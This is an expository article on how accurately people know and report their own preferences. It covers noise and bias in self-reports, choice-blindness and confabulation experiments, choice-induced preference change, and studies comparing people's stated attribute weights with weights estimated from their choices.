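# How well people know their own preferences: noise, context, sleep, fatigue and mood in reports of what one values

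## What it means to know, or misreport, a preference

Self-knowledge of preferences is a person's ability to say correctly what they want, what matters to them and how much. Pollsters, doctors, economists and psychologists rely on it whenever they ask people to rate or rank things, and so does anyone weighing up a job offer. But the answers vary. A person who rates a holiday plan 7 out of 10 in the morning may rate it 5 after a long day, or 8 when a friend words the question differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) contrasts philosophers who reason without experiments, who have tended to stress how secure self-knowledge is, with experimenters, who have tended to stress its failures.

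A person's answer may change because they changed their mind, or because they had never considered the matter until someone asked. A changed answer therefore does not prove that they were wrong about themselves. Telling these cases apart requires some definitions and one small equation.

### Preferences, values and utility

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference concerns value, whereas a belief concerns fact. It also involves a comparison, so "coffee is good" does not express a preference. A value here means something, such as honesty or security, that a person cares about in a lasting way and draws on when forming preferences.

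Utility is a number assigned to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers:

$$u(A) > u(B) \text{ if and only if the person prefers } A \text{ to } B$$

If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this, and so do 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean an amount of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure such an amount and that economists should make do with rankings. Saying *how much* more someone prefers tea takes extra assumptions, and usually extra data, such as their choices between lotteries. A rating out of ten relies on an assumption of this kind, that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

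Researchers learn about preferences in two ways. People report stated preferences in words or on a scale, while observers infer revealed preferences from what people choose. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because researchers can treat a spoken answer either as behaviour to be explained like any other or as testimony from someone with privileged access to their own mind.

Philosophers use "introspection" to mean learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way that others cannot. Seeing an angry face in the mirror and concluding that one is angry does not count, since anyone in the room could do the same. Predicting how one will feel if one's candidate loses in November does not count either, because that feeling is in the future. "Self-report" is a broader term that covers any answer a person gives to a question about their own preferences, feelings or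 reasons, however they arrived at it. Somebody may conclude that they like Thai food because they keep driving across town to get it. Their report is probably true, but they did not reach it by introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts hearing a song in one's head with inferring that it must be there because one has been humming it. Whether a report is accurate is therefore a separate question from how the person arrived at it, and evidence on one often doesn't settle the other.

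### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think wanting something and liking it involve different processes in the brain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in brain regions central to reward. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued anything else, but they still made the normal facial expressions of liking, such as licking their lips, when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths.

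People's choices can show a preference that they don't report. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. They said both buttons gave placebo and often insisted they were sampling the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

The cocaine result is a problem for research on self-report because sincere people misdescribed what they were pursuing while they were pursuing it. But it involved a barely detectable dose in habitual users, an extreme case that shows little about how well people know which flat they would like to rent. Researchers also dispute how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory that the same specification of a reward accounts for both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving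 it, so wanting and liking should normally occur together. The practical lesson is only that a questionnaire should make clear which of the two it measures. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* gives "How much do you want to eat this item right now?" as an example of a question about wanting, and lists effort as the behavioural alternative.

### Four reasons why two reports differ

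A simple model of a single answer has three parts:

$$\text{report} = \text{preference} + \text{effect of the present state} + \text{random error}$$

The state is a temporary condition of the person, such as being short of sleep, tired, hungry or in a bad mood. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, give the example of someone ranking foods on a full stomach. The random error covers everything that pushes an answer up on one occasion and down on another for no lasting reason. The model is crude because it assumes that the parts simply add together and that the person had a preference before being asked. It still lets us specify what has gone wrong when two answers disagree.

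Noise is the random part of a report, and taking more measurements reduces its effect. In a short online survey, Liang and his co-authors asked people to rank ten life values, such as benevolence and power, twice within minutes. They picked life values because these normally take years to change. Yet 81% of the values that people had put in sixth place moved the second time, against 54% of those in first place. People probably hadn't changed their values, but barely distinguished the ones in the middle of the list and had to rank them anyway. Noise can also make two methods disagree when nobody's preference has changed. *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) reports that more people favour the option with higher utility when they choose than when they rate, because choosing is more sensitive to differences in utility and ratings are sometimes noisier.

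Bias is a systematic shift that taking more measurements does not reduce. In a form well known to survey researchers, people over-report what their culture approves of and under-report what it does not. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* describes this as one of the most frequent types of response bias. Such a bias adds another term to the equation, alongside the one for the present state. To deal with it, a researcher has to remove or vary its cause, or estimate the size of the bias and subtract it.

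Two reports can also differ because the preference itself changed. Someone who comes to doubt that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, and both their old answer and their new one were correct when they gave them. Bodily changes may also change preferences, since eating varies with blood sugar and many habits vary with age. However, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is a stable preference responding to new prices and information. When a preference really has changed, averaging the two reports is a mistake because the average was true at neither time, so each report needs a date.

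The last possibility is that the preference is constructed, meaning that the person forms it while answering and has no stored ranking to look up. The model then has no existing preference to measure. Wording and the other options offered help to form the preference, so it makes little sense to call their influence a distortion. Averaging over many wordings may still be useful, but it summarizes how the person responds to wordings rather than measuring an existing preference. It helps to give people time and information before the question, and to record the conditions under which they answer. It is not settled how often people construct preferences. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value states of health, suggests that preferences may develop during questioning for a minority of people, and found little sign that reflection altered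 them. Most people have thought about health, so construction is probably more common for an unfamiliar product or an obscure policy.

Real change and bias are the hardest pair to tell apart. Suppose a tired person rates a party one point lower than they would after a good night's sleep. Tiredness has biased the answer if the question was how much they enjoy parties in general, but the lower rating may be accurate if the question was whether they want to go tonight. The rating is the same in both cases, so telling bias from real change requires knowing which question it was meant to answer.

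### A worked example

Take a person whose true rating of some option is 6.0, and whose single reports carry a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. One report could easily come out as 4.5 or 7.5. Now average nine independent reports. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports:

$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{9}} = 0.5$$

So the average will land within about 0.5 of the truth roughly two times in three.

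Suppose instead that the person makes all nine reports when tired, and that tiredness lowers each report by 1. The average is now around 5.0. With 900 tired reports, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.05, but the average stays near 5.0. Even an unlimited number of tired reports would leave an error of 1, which is larger than the typical error of about 0.87 from averaging just three rested reports.

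Whether a state such as tiredness adds noise or bias to a person's reports depends on when the reports are collected. If the person's tiredness varies around its usual level and the questions are timed independently of it, the effects largely cancel. If a survey always arrives at eleven at night, the effects do not cancel, and the reports are biased toward how the person answers at that hour.

The arithmetic also assumes that the errors are independent. Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026) point out in *Rating or comparing?* that people who rate many things in a row may recall earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. If the errors in the nine reports had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 instead of 0.5, making it slightly less precise than the average of two independent reports. No number of further reports would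 bring the standard deviation below 1.06.

### Testing a report without an answer key

The example was easy because it stipulated the true rating, which real studies don't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, philosophers recognise no practical measure of attitudes that overrides a person's own report, and medicine has none for pain either. Psychologists have tried to avoid relying on self-report by using speeded sorting tasks such as the Implicit Association Test, but critics have found that its results vary from one occasion to the next and predict behaviour poorly, so it is a weak check on anyone's sincere answer.

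One workaround is to study judgments that have a right answer. Gronau, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Do Discrete Choice Experiments and Rating Scales Elicit the Same Preference Judgments?*, had people judge the saturation of visual stimuli both by choosing and by rating. A model in which one internal impression fed both kinds of response accounted for the data. This is good evidence about the response formats but weaker evidence about preferences, since judging how vivid a colour is differs from judging how much one wants something. Researchers who study preferences directly have to use other standards in place of a right answer, and there are four main ones.

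The most popular way to check a reported preference is to look at the person's later choices. If people say they care most about the size of a home and then rent the biggest one they can afford, their report predicted a choice that matters. When report and choice conflict, though, the choice may be the less accurate guide to what the person prefers. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) discuss four companies that changed the default in their pension plans. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the firm. When they were enrolled automatically and could opt out, 86% to 96% were. It is implausible that the new default doubled employees' desire to save, so enrollment doesn't reliably show how much they wanted to.

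The same paper shows how one person can reveal two opposite preferences. For example, a person might give everything after the present moment half weight and consider an investment that takes 4 units of utility and returns 6 one period later. Well in advance, they value the investment at −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, so they plan to make it. When the day arrives, the loss counts in full, the value becomes −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and they back out. If they had told a survey that they wanted to invest, backing out would hardly show that they had misreported. Beshears and his co-authors conclude that economists should combine several kinds of evidence about people's real interests, including self-reports and choices made after long experience.

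Asking someone the same question repeatedly shows how noisy their answers are, and reliability statistics measure this noise. Repetition cannot reveal a stable bias, because the tired rater in the example would keep answering about 5.0. People may also repeat an answer only because they remember it.

Comparing people with outside observers tells us more about how people arrive at their reports than about whether the reports are true. Morris and his co-authors had people make 100 choices between homes or films, then say how much weight they had given each attribute. A separate group saw all of a person's choices and guessed that person's weights, and were paid for accuracy. If the observers are as accurate as the chooser, inference from behaviour could explain everything the chooser got right. If the chooser is more accurate, that suggests the chooser knows something the observers don't. The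 comparison still requires a standard of accuracy, which the researchers took from a statistical model of the choices themselves.

The remaining substitute is an experiment that changes a known cause. An experimenter who randomly keeps half the participants awake all night can measure how far sleep loss shifts their ratings, but the shift alone doesn't show whether their reports became biased or their preferences changed. The method works best for testing the reasons people give. If an experimenter makes the position of a pair of stockings on a table influence which pair shoppers choose, and the shoppers deny that position mattered, they are wrong about why they chose that pair but may still be right that they preferred it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists who made that experiment famous, thought people could know their attitudes themselves with "near certainty". The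 philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He argues that a shopper who says "I thought this pair was softest" may be wrong about what caused the choice and may never have judged that pair the softest.

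## Experiments in which people misreport why they chose

To show that someone has given a false reason for a choice, an experimenter has to know a true one, so experimenters usually introduce it themselves. They randomly assign people to two groups, expose only one group to some factor, and compare what the groups choose. If the choices differ, the factor influenced at least some people. The experimenters then ask people for their reasons and check whether they mention the factor.

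### Planted causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many older experiments and added several small ones. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including some that the experimenters had picked to influence later answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the share of the intended answers from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

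A doubling is a large effect, but it reveals little about any one student. If 20 of 100 cued students say "Tide" and 10 of 100 uncued students do, the cue produced about 10 of the 20 answers, and nothing in the data shows which 10. A student who says "My mother uses Tide" may be one of those who would have said it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared totals:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{number who report that the cue influenced them}}{\text{cued students giving the target} - \text{uncued students giving it}}$$

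When the experimenters asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. Depending on the target word, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the number who had probably been influenced. Even a figure of 100% would not have shown that students knew what had influenced them, because those who reported an influence might not have been the ones who were influenced.

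The stockings study has the same structure, although the experimenters discovered the influence on people's choices by accident. They had been trying, without success, to sway people with the smell of the stockings. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

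People also credited causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

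Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason draw on a theory about what tends to cause that sort of reaction, without looking inward at all. They usually share this theory with the people around them. It seems plausible, for example, that squalor makes a sad story sadder, but not that the position of stockings on a table makes people like them. On this account, people will be right whenever the shared theory is right, and an outsider who knows only the basic facts of the situation should explain the reaction just as well.

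Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a file about a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts in it, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her and then said how each fact had affected their judgments. Observers who never saw the file guessed what the effects would be. For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' were about as low.

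This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts, and with so few points an observed correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging can also hide insight. If the spilled coffee endeared the applicant to half the readers and irritated the other half, and every reader described her own reaction correctly, both averages would be near zero. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers could. In the comparison described in the next section, Morris and his co-authors avoid the averaging problem by testing each chooser separately.

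Newell and Shanks also object to how Nisbett and Wilson tested awareness. A fair test, they argue, should keep things like the wish to look sensible from distorting people's answers. It should ask about what drove the decision, come as soon as possible afterwards, and give people the same cues they had when deciding. They think the stockings study fails because it asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers looked at the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose they followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". With identical pairs, that rule always ends at the right-most pair. The shoppers would then have been judging quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had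 unconsciously influenced her.

The objection is a good argument against the claim that position influenced shoppers unconsciously. But nobody asked the shoppers about such a rule, so there is no evidence that they knew they were using it. They were also still wrong about a practical question, whether they would have picked a different pair if the experimenters had laid the pairs out in another order.

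A commentary published with Newell and Shanks' review objects that the stockings are a poor test of introspection. The pairs were identical, so shoppers had no real reason to prefer one, and any reason they gave had to be false. This seems right about the stockings, but Nisbett and Wilson also had 378 people evaluate four different nightgowns. These people had real differences to judge, and they still chose the right-most nightgown far too often without mentioning its position.

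### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) at Lund University in Sweden used a technique from card magic to show when a particular person misreports their reasons, which group results cannot do. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table. On some trials, the experimenter uses a hidden duplicate to pass the participant the face they just rejected. The participant picks up the photograph, looks at it and explains why they chose it.

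Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenters swapped the faces in three of them. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the total was at most 26%. Participants noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

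Some of the explanations could not have been true. A participant who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman, but was handed one of a dark-haired woman, might say she had picked it for the dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did or chose something. A few participants instead praised a smile while holding a photograph of someone solemn, so they had kept some trace of their original reason. Independent raters judged the explanations of swapped choices to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Johansson and his co-authors raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are mostly confabulated too. The similarity does not establish that, since a sincere guess can sound exactly like an accurate memory.

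Perhaps people pay little attention to photographs of strangers. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. For either the jam or the tea, the experimenter secretly turned both jars over after the shopper had tried the two samples, so a shopper who tried the favourite again got the other one.

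The researchers counted a swap as detected even if a shopper said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Shoppers still detected only 33% of the jam swaps and 32% of the tea swaps. They detected no more than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Half the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose, which the researchers expected to make them more alert. It made no difference for jam, and for tea those shoppers detected fewer swaps, 20% against 46%. So indifference to the outcome does not obviously explain the missed swaps, although a free packet of tea is a small stake. Strength of preference may matter more, since shoppers who detected a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed one. The tea results showed no such difference.

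People can fail to notice when their stated moral opinions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current controversies. As each person turned the page, a strip of the questionnaire peeled away, exposing two statements with the opposite meaning next to the person's original marks. When asked to read out and defend their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the view they had rejected minutes earlier.

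Politeness can't fully explain why people don't mention the swap. In a doctoral thesis on choice blindness, Vogel told participants to look out for false feedback, and they still missed it. Another possible explanation is that people trust the experimenter more than their own memory.

Participants noticed far more of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment, but after one of the three swapped choices the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant before they could turn it over. The interviewer steered the participant away from justifications and back to the moment of choosing by asking what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. Participants then detected 80% of those swaps. Without the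 interview, detection was about as low as in the original experiment, where it was roughly 20% after correcting for participants becoming suspicious once they had detected a swap.

Petitmengin and her co-authors conclude that, with help, people can gain access to how they decide. Their result does show that participants had kept more information about their choice than the usual procedure brings out. But someone who has spent several minutes recalling a face will be better at noticing that the next face is different. Detecting the swap tests memory for *what* participants chose, not whether their descriptions of *how* they chose were accurate. Checking those descriptions would require a cause known to the experimenter, as in the detergent study.

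People sometimes seem to judge whether they got what they wanted by whether they made the right movement. In experiments reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. These false rejections then changed their later preferences.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

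People who accept a swapped face and praise it may come to like it. In *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), participants chose between the same pairs of faces twice. In the second round, they picked their originally chosen face 93% of the time if it had not been swapped in the first round, but only 56% of the time if it had.

The 93% figure shows that the first choices were not random. People may miss swaps more often when their preferences are weaker, but this explains little of the drop from 93% to 56%. Even if every natural reversal (7% of choices) fell among the roughly three-quarters of pairs for which people miss a swap, about 9% of those choices would reverse, compared with the 44% that did. It is less clear what caused the drop, because participants not only believed they had chosen the swapped face but had also looked at it again and thought up reasons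 for liking it.

The idea that choosing changes liking is much older. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. They rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many later studies repeated the procedure with other groups, including young children, people with amnesia and capuchin monkeys.

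Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the procedure would give this result even if choosing changed nothing. The first ratings are noisy, and the choice is further evidence of what the person preferred all along. Take someone whose true ratings of two objects are 6.5 and 5.5 but who happens to rate both of them 6. Suppose they pick the one they really prefer 80% of the time. If their second ratings are right on average, the expected gap in favour of the chosen object is

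$$0.8 \times (+1) + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

The gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected objects has grown from 0 to 0.6, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. A control group that rates the objects twice without choosing won't reveal the problem, because its objects can't be sorted into chosen and rejected. Brehm made the problem worse by excluding the 21% of participants who chose the object they had rated lower, which left people who had a stronger preference for the chosen object to begin with.

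A better control group would rate everything twice and choose only afterwards, when its choices could no longer affect the ratings. In the example, this group would show the same gap of 0.6, so only a larger gap in the main group would be evidence that choosing changed the ratings.

Another solution is to stop people's tastes from determining the choice. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people pressed one of two keys to "choose" between holiday destinations they could not see. The computer assigned the destinations at random and revealed them only afterwards. People's later ratings still shifted toward the destination they thought they had chosen. The swapped photographs answer the objection even more directly, because participants came to favour the face they had originally liked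 less.

Hornsby and Love's own experiments suggest that the effect can spread to things people weren't choosing between. Participants picked one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They then learned the candidate's view on an issue such as abortion or immigration, and became more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. Agreement can't have guided the choice, since participants didn't yet know the view. But they may simply have been more easily persuaded by a candidate they liked, which is a different process from learning their tastes from their own choices.

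The same paper cites shopping records from 283,000 British consumers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. This is weaker evidence, because people with strong tastes make up a growing share of those who keep buying the same product, so the pattern could arise even if nobody's tastes changed.

Choosing between things probably changes how much people like them, but Brehm's design cannot show by how much. The idea that choices affect liking is close to the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do.

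### Not knowing the cause and not knowing the preference

People can be wrong about why they prefer something, like the shoppers who denied that position mattered, and still be right about what they prefer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the sceptics, argues that they fault introspection for missing the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself.

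The two kinds of ignorance are related, however. A shopper who doesn't know that the order of the nightgowns influenced her will expect to make the same choice when the order changes. She may be wrong about that even if she reports her present preference accurately.

Choice blindness can be interpreted in two ways. The participant may still prefer the original face and say something false when she praises the other. Or her preference may have changed, so that she is right about what she now likes and wrong only in thinking that she liked it all along. The second round of choices suggests that both happen. When participants were free to take either face, they chose the formerly rejected one in 44% of the swapped pairs, which fits a real change. In the other 56% they went back to the first face, and any who had accepted the swap had probably just misdescribed a preference they still had.

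People can miss even a large change in their own views. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the issue in small groups with a well-prepared confederate who argued against their views. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that the answers would be checked, but these students remembered having opposed busing from the start. Students who had not taken part in a discussion recalled their earlier views accurately. The students who changed their minds were presumably reporting their current views truthfully, and the change could be seen only by checking the questionnaires from the first session.

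## Studies that compare reported priorities with actual choices

People have no reason to suspect that a pair of stockings appeals to them because of where it lies on a table. Self-knowledge usually concerns more ordinary things, such as whether someone hunting for a flat cares more about space or a short commute, which every advertisement lists. To test this kind of knowledge, researchers have people make many choices, work out from the choices how much each feature counted, and then ask them how much they think it counted.

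### Working out weights from choices

An attribute weight is how strongly one feature of an option counts in a person's choices. In the simplest model, the person scores an option on each attribute, multiplies each score by that attribute's weight and adds up the results. If homes differ only in size and kitchen quality, the value of a home is

$$V = w_{\text{size}} \times \text{size} + w_{\text{kitchen}} \times \text{kitchen}$$

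Suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 values A at 0.66 and B at 0.48, so they choose A. A researcher who sees only that choice can infer that size counts at least 1.5 times as much as the kitchen, because choosing A means gaining 0.4 in size and giving up 0.6 in kitchen quality. If someone who chose A later refuses to give up 0.6 in kitchen quality for 0.3 more size, size must count less than twice as much. Further choices narrow the range.

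Real people are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives probabilities:

$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

The number β measures how consistently the person chooses the option they value more. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose that option. A computer then searches for the weights and the β that best fit the whole set of choices.

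Many people don't fully weigh every attribute, so Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: considering a single attribute, treating every attribute that matters as equally important, and noticing which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. These combine into six methods of choosing, including full weighing, which was the best fit for only 40% of participants. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used full weighing, so they may have classed some accurate people as mistaken. To check their procedure, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose weights and shortcuts they had set. It identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

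### Homes and films

In each of the 100 choices, a table described the two options by nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine weights estimated from that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films.

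The reported weights were also close to the estimated ones in absolute terms. On a scale from −1 to 1, they differed from the estimates by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. The correlation alone could not show this, because someone who reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

About half the people choosing homes went by a single attribute, as did 15% of those choosing films. They could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute. Excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People might also do well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes but only 0.42 for films. People choosing films seem to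 have known roughly which attributes mattered to them, but to have known less about the relative importance of those attributes.

They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35%, 36% and 47% of participants in the three studies correctly reported whether they had used each shortcut, against 17% expected by chance. The fitting procedure makes some mistakes, but too few to explain why more than half the reports were wrong.

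Morris and his co-authors also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and the highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80. Their average prediction for the methods, 36%, was much more accurate. Earlier research gave them some reason to be pessimistic about the weights. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports that when researchers measure the same person's weights in two different ways, the correlations typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70.

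Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and his co-authors could not predict who would be accurate from participants' attention, reasoning ability, experience of renting or watching films, or ratings of their own insight. Some of the variation must be noise, since a correlation over nine attributes is an imprecise measure of one person, but they found no sign that people who feel insightful know their weights better.

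### Comparing choosers with observers

Even a correlation of 0.86 would not show that people had identified their priorities by introspection. They might have inferred them from their choices, as Bem's theory suggests, or reported what they assumed everyone wants in a home, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

An outsider could also use both of these methods, so Morris and his co-authors compared the choosers with observers. Each of the 421 observers saw the same tables as one chooser for the same length of time, clicked on the option the chooser had taken, and answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

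The observers still did worse than the choosers, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right combination of shortcuts. The choosers therefore knew something more, but the observers' 0.63 for homes is still high, so an outsider can learn a good deal about someone's priorities from 100 choices.

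Choosers may not have learned their priorities through introspection. A chooser can remember the flats she has lived in, and may have learned years ago that she hates small rooms. The researchers looked for signs of this, but people with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to their chooser. These checks are indirect, and demographic similarity is a poor substitute for knowing someone's history, because two people of the same age and background can feel quite differently about small rooms. Some choosers may also have remembered a decision. A person who decides after seeing ten homes to judge by location alone can report this later as she would report any other plan.

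Morris and his co-authors suggest a better test, in which subtle visual cues change how people weigh attributes and people then try to report how their own weights changed. Because these changes would be hard to guess, people could not easily report them accurately by relying on old memories or general theories about themselves.

Another approach is to ask people before they choose, when they have no choices in the experiment to draw conclusions from. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, had people choose 52 times between money for themselves and money for a charity. For each person they estimated a number α, the value of a dollar to the charity relative to a dollar for oneself:

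$$\Delta V = s - \alpha c$$

Here *s* is the amount the person could keep and *c* the amount the charity could get. Someone who gives up $2 so that the charity gets $5 must have an α above 0.4. If the same person would rather keep $2 than send the charity $4, their α must be below 0.5. The participants also made 52 choices between gift cards for two shops. They adjusted the proportions of two coloured bars to report how much they wanted each reward relative to the other.

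The reports had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 with the estimates, including reports people gave before making any choices. This counts against the idea that people were only observing their own behaviour. However, only 30 people reported in advance, and they may then have tried to choose in line with the preferences they had stated.

### Whether people overstate their generosity

People have a reason to exaggerate how much they want to help others. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (Carlson and colleagues, 2023) compared reports of this motive with reports of motives that don't affect a person's self-image. In five experiments with 2,191 participants, reports of how much people wanted different outcomes correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the experimenters changed how willing people were to benefit others, the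 reports changed too. Someone repeating a fixed belief such as "I'm generous" would not have reported the change, though someone who observed her own new choices might have.

The experiments also found that some people tended to distort how much they wanted to benefit others, namely those whose motives fell short of their own standards. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, by Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, found a similar pattern in memory. In experiments with 3,190 people, participants tended to recall having been more generous than they were, even when accurate recall earned them money. This happened chiefly among people who had violated their own idea of fairness. Carlson stressed in a PsyPost interview, *Selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous*, that most participants had acted in a way they considered moral and remembered it accurately.

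Reports can correlate highly with choices and still be biased. If everyone overstated their generosity by the same amount, the correlation would not change. A bias confined to a minority is harder to correct than a shared one, because subtracting a fixed amount from every report would make everyone else look less generous than they are.

### Choosing a school

Studies of school choice give a less flattering picture of self-knowledge. Many American school-choice policies rely on parents knowing what they want from a school. Cash and Oppenheimer had people make 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They estimated the utility that each person attached to every level of an attribute, then calculated its weight from the distance between the best level and the worst:

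$$\text{weight}_j = 100 \times \frac{\text{best}_j - \text{worst}_j}{\sum_i (\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i)}$$

If going from the worst graduation rate to the best adds 3 units of utility, and the corresponding increases for all seven attributes add up to 12, then graduation rate has a weight of 25%. Afterwards, participants stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

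The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.52 in a mixed group of adults and 0.54 among parents of high-school-aged children, who might be expected to know their priorities better. It was 0.48 when the attributes included less academic ones, such as crime and emotional support. In another study, some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an invented ratings website. Seeing the grade did not make them more accurate, and they underestimated how much it influenced them. The grade's average estimated weight was 12% to 17%, depending on the version of the task, while its average stated weight was 6% to 12%.

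Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and so choose worse schools. Their evidence is that choosing by the stated weights would have led to a different school in 16–21% of cases. But two random choices among three schools would differ 67% of the time, so the stated weights matched actual choices much better than chance. The schools were also imaginary, and none of the studies checked whether anyone was unhappy with their choice.

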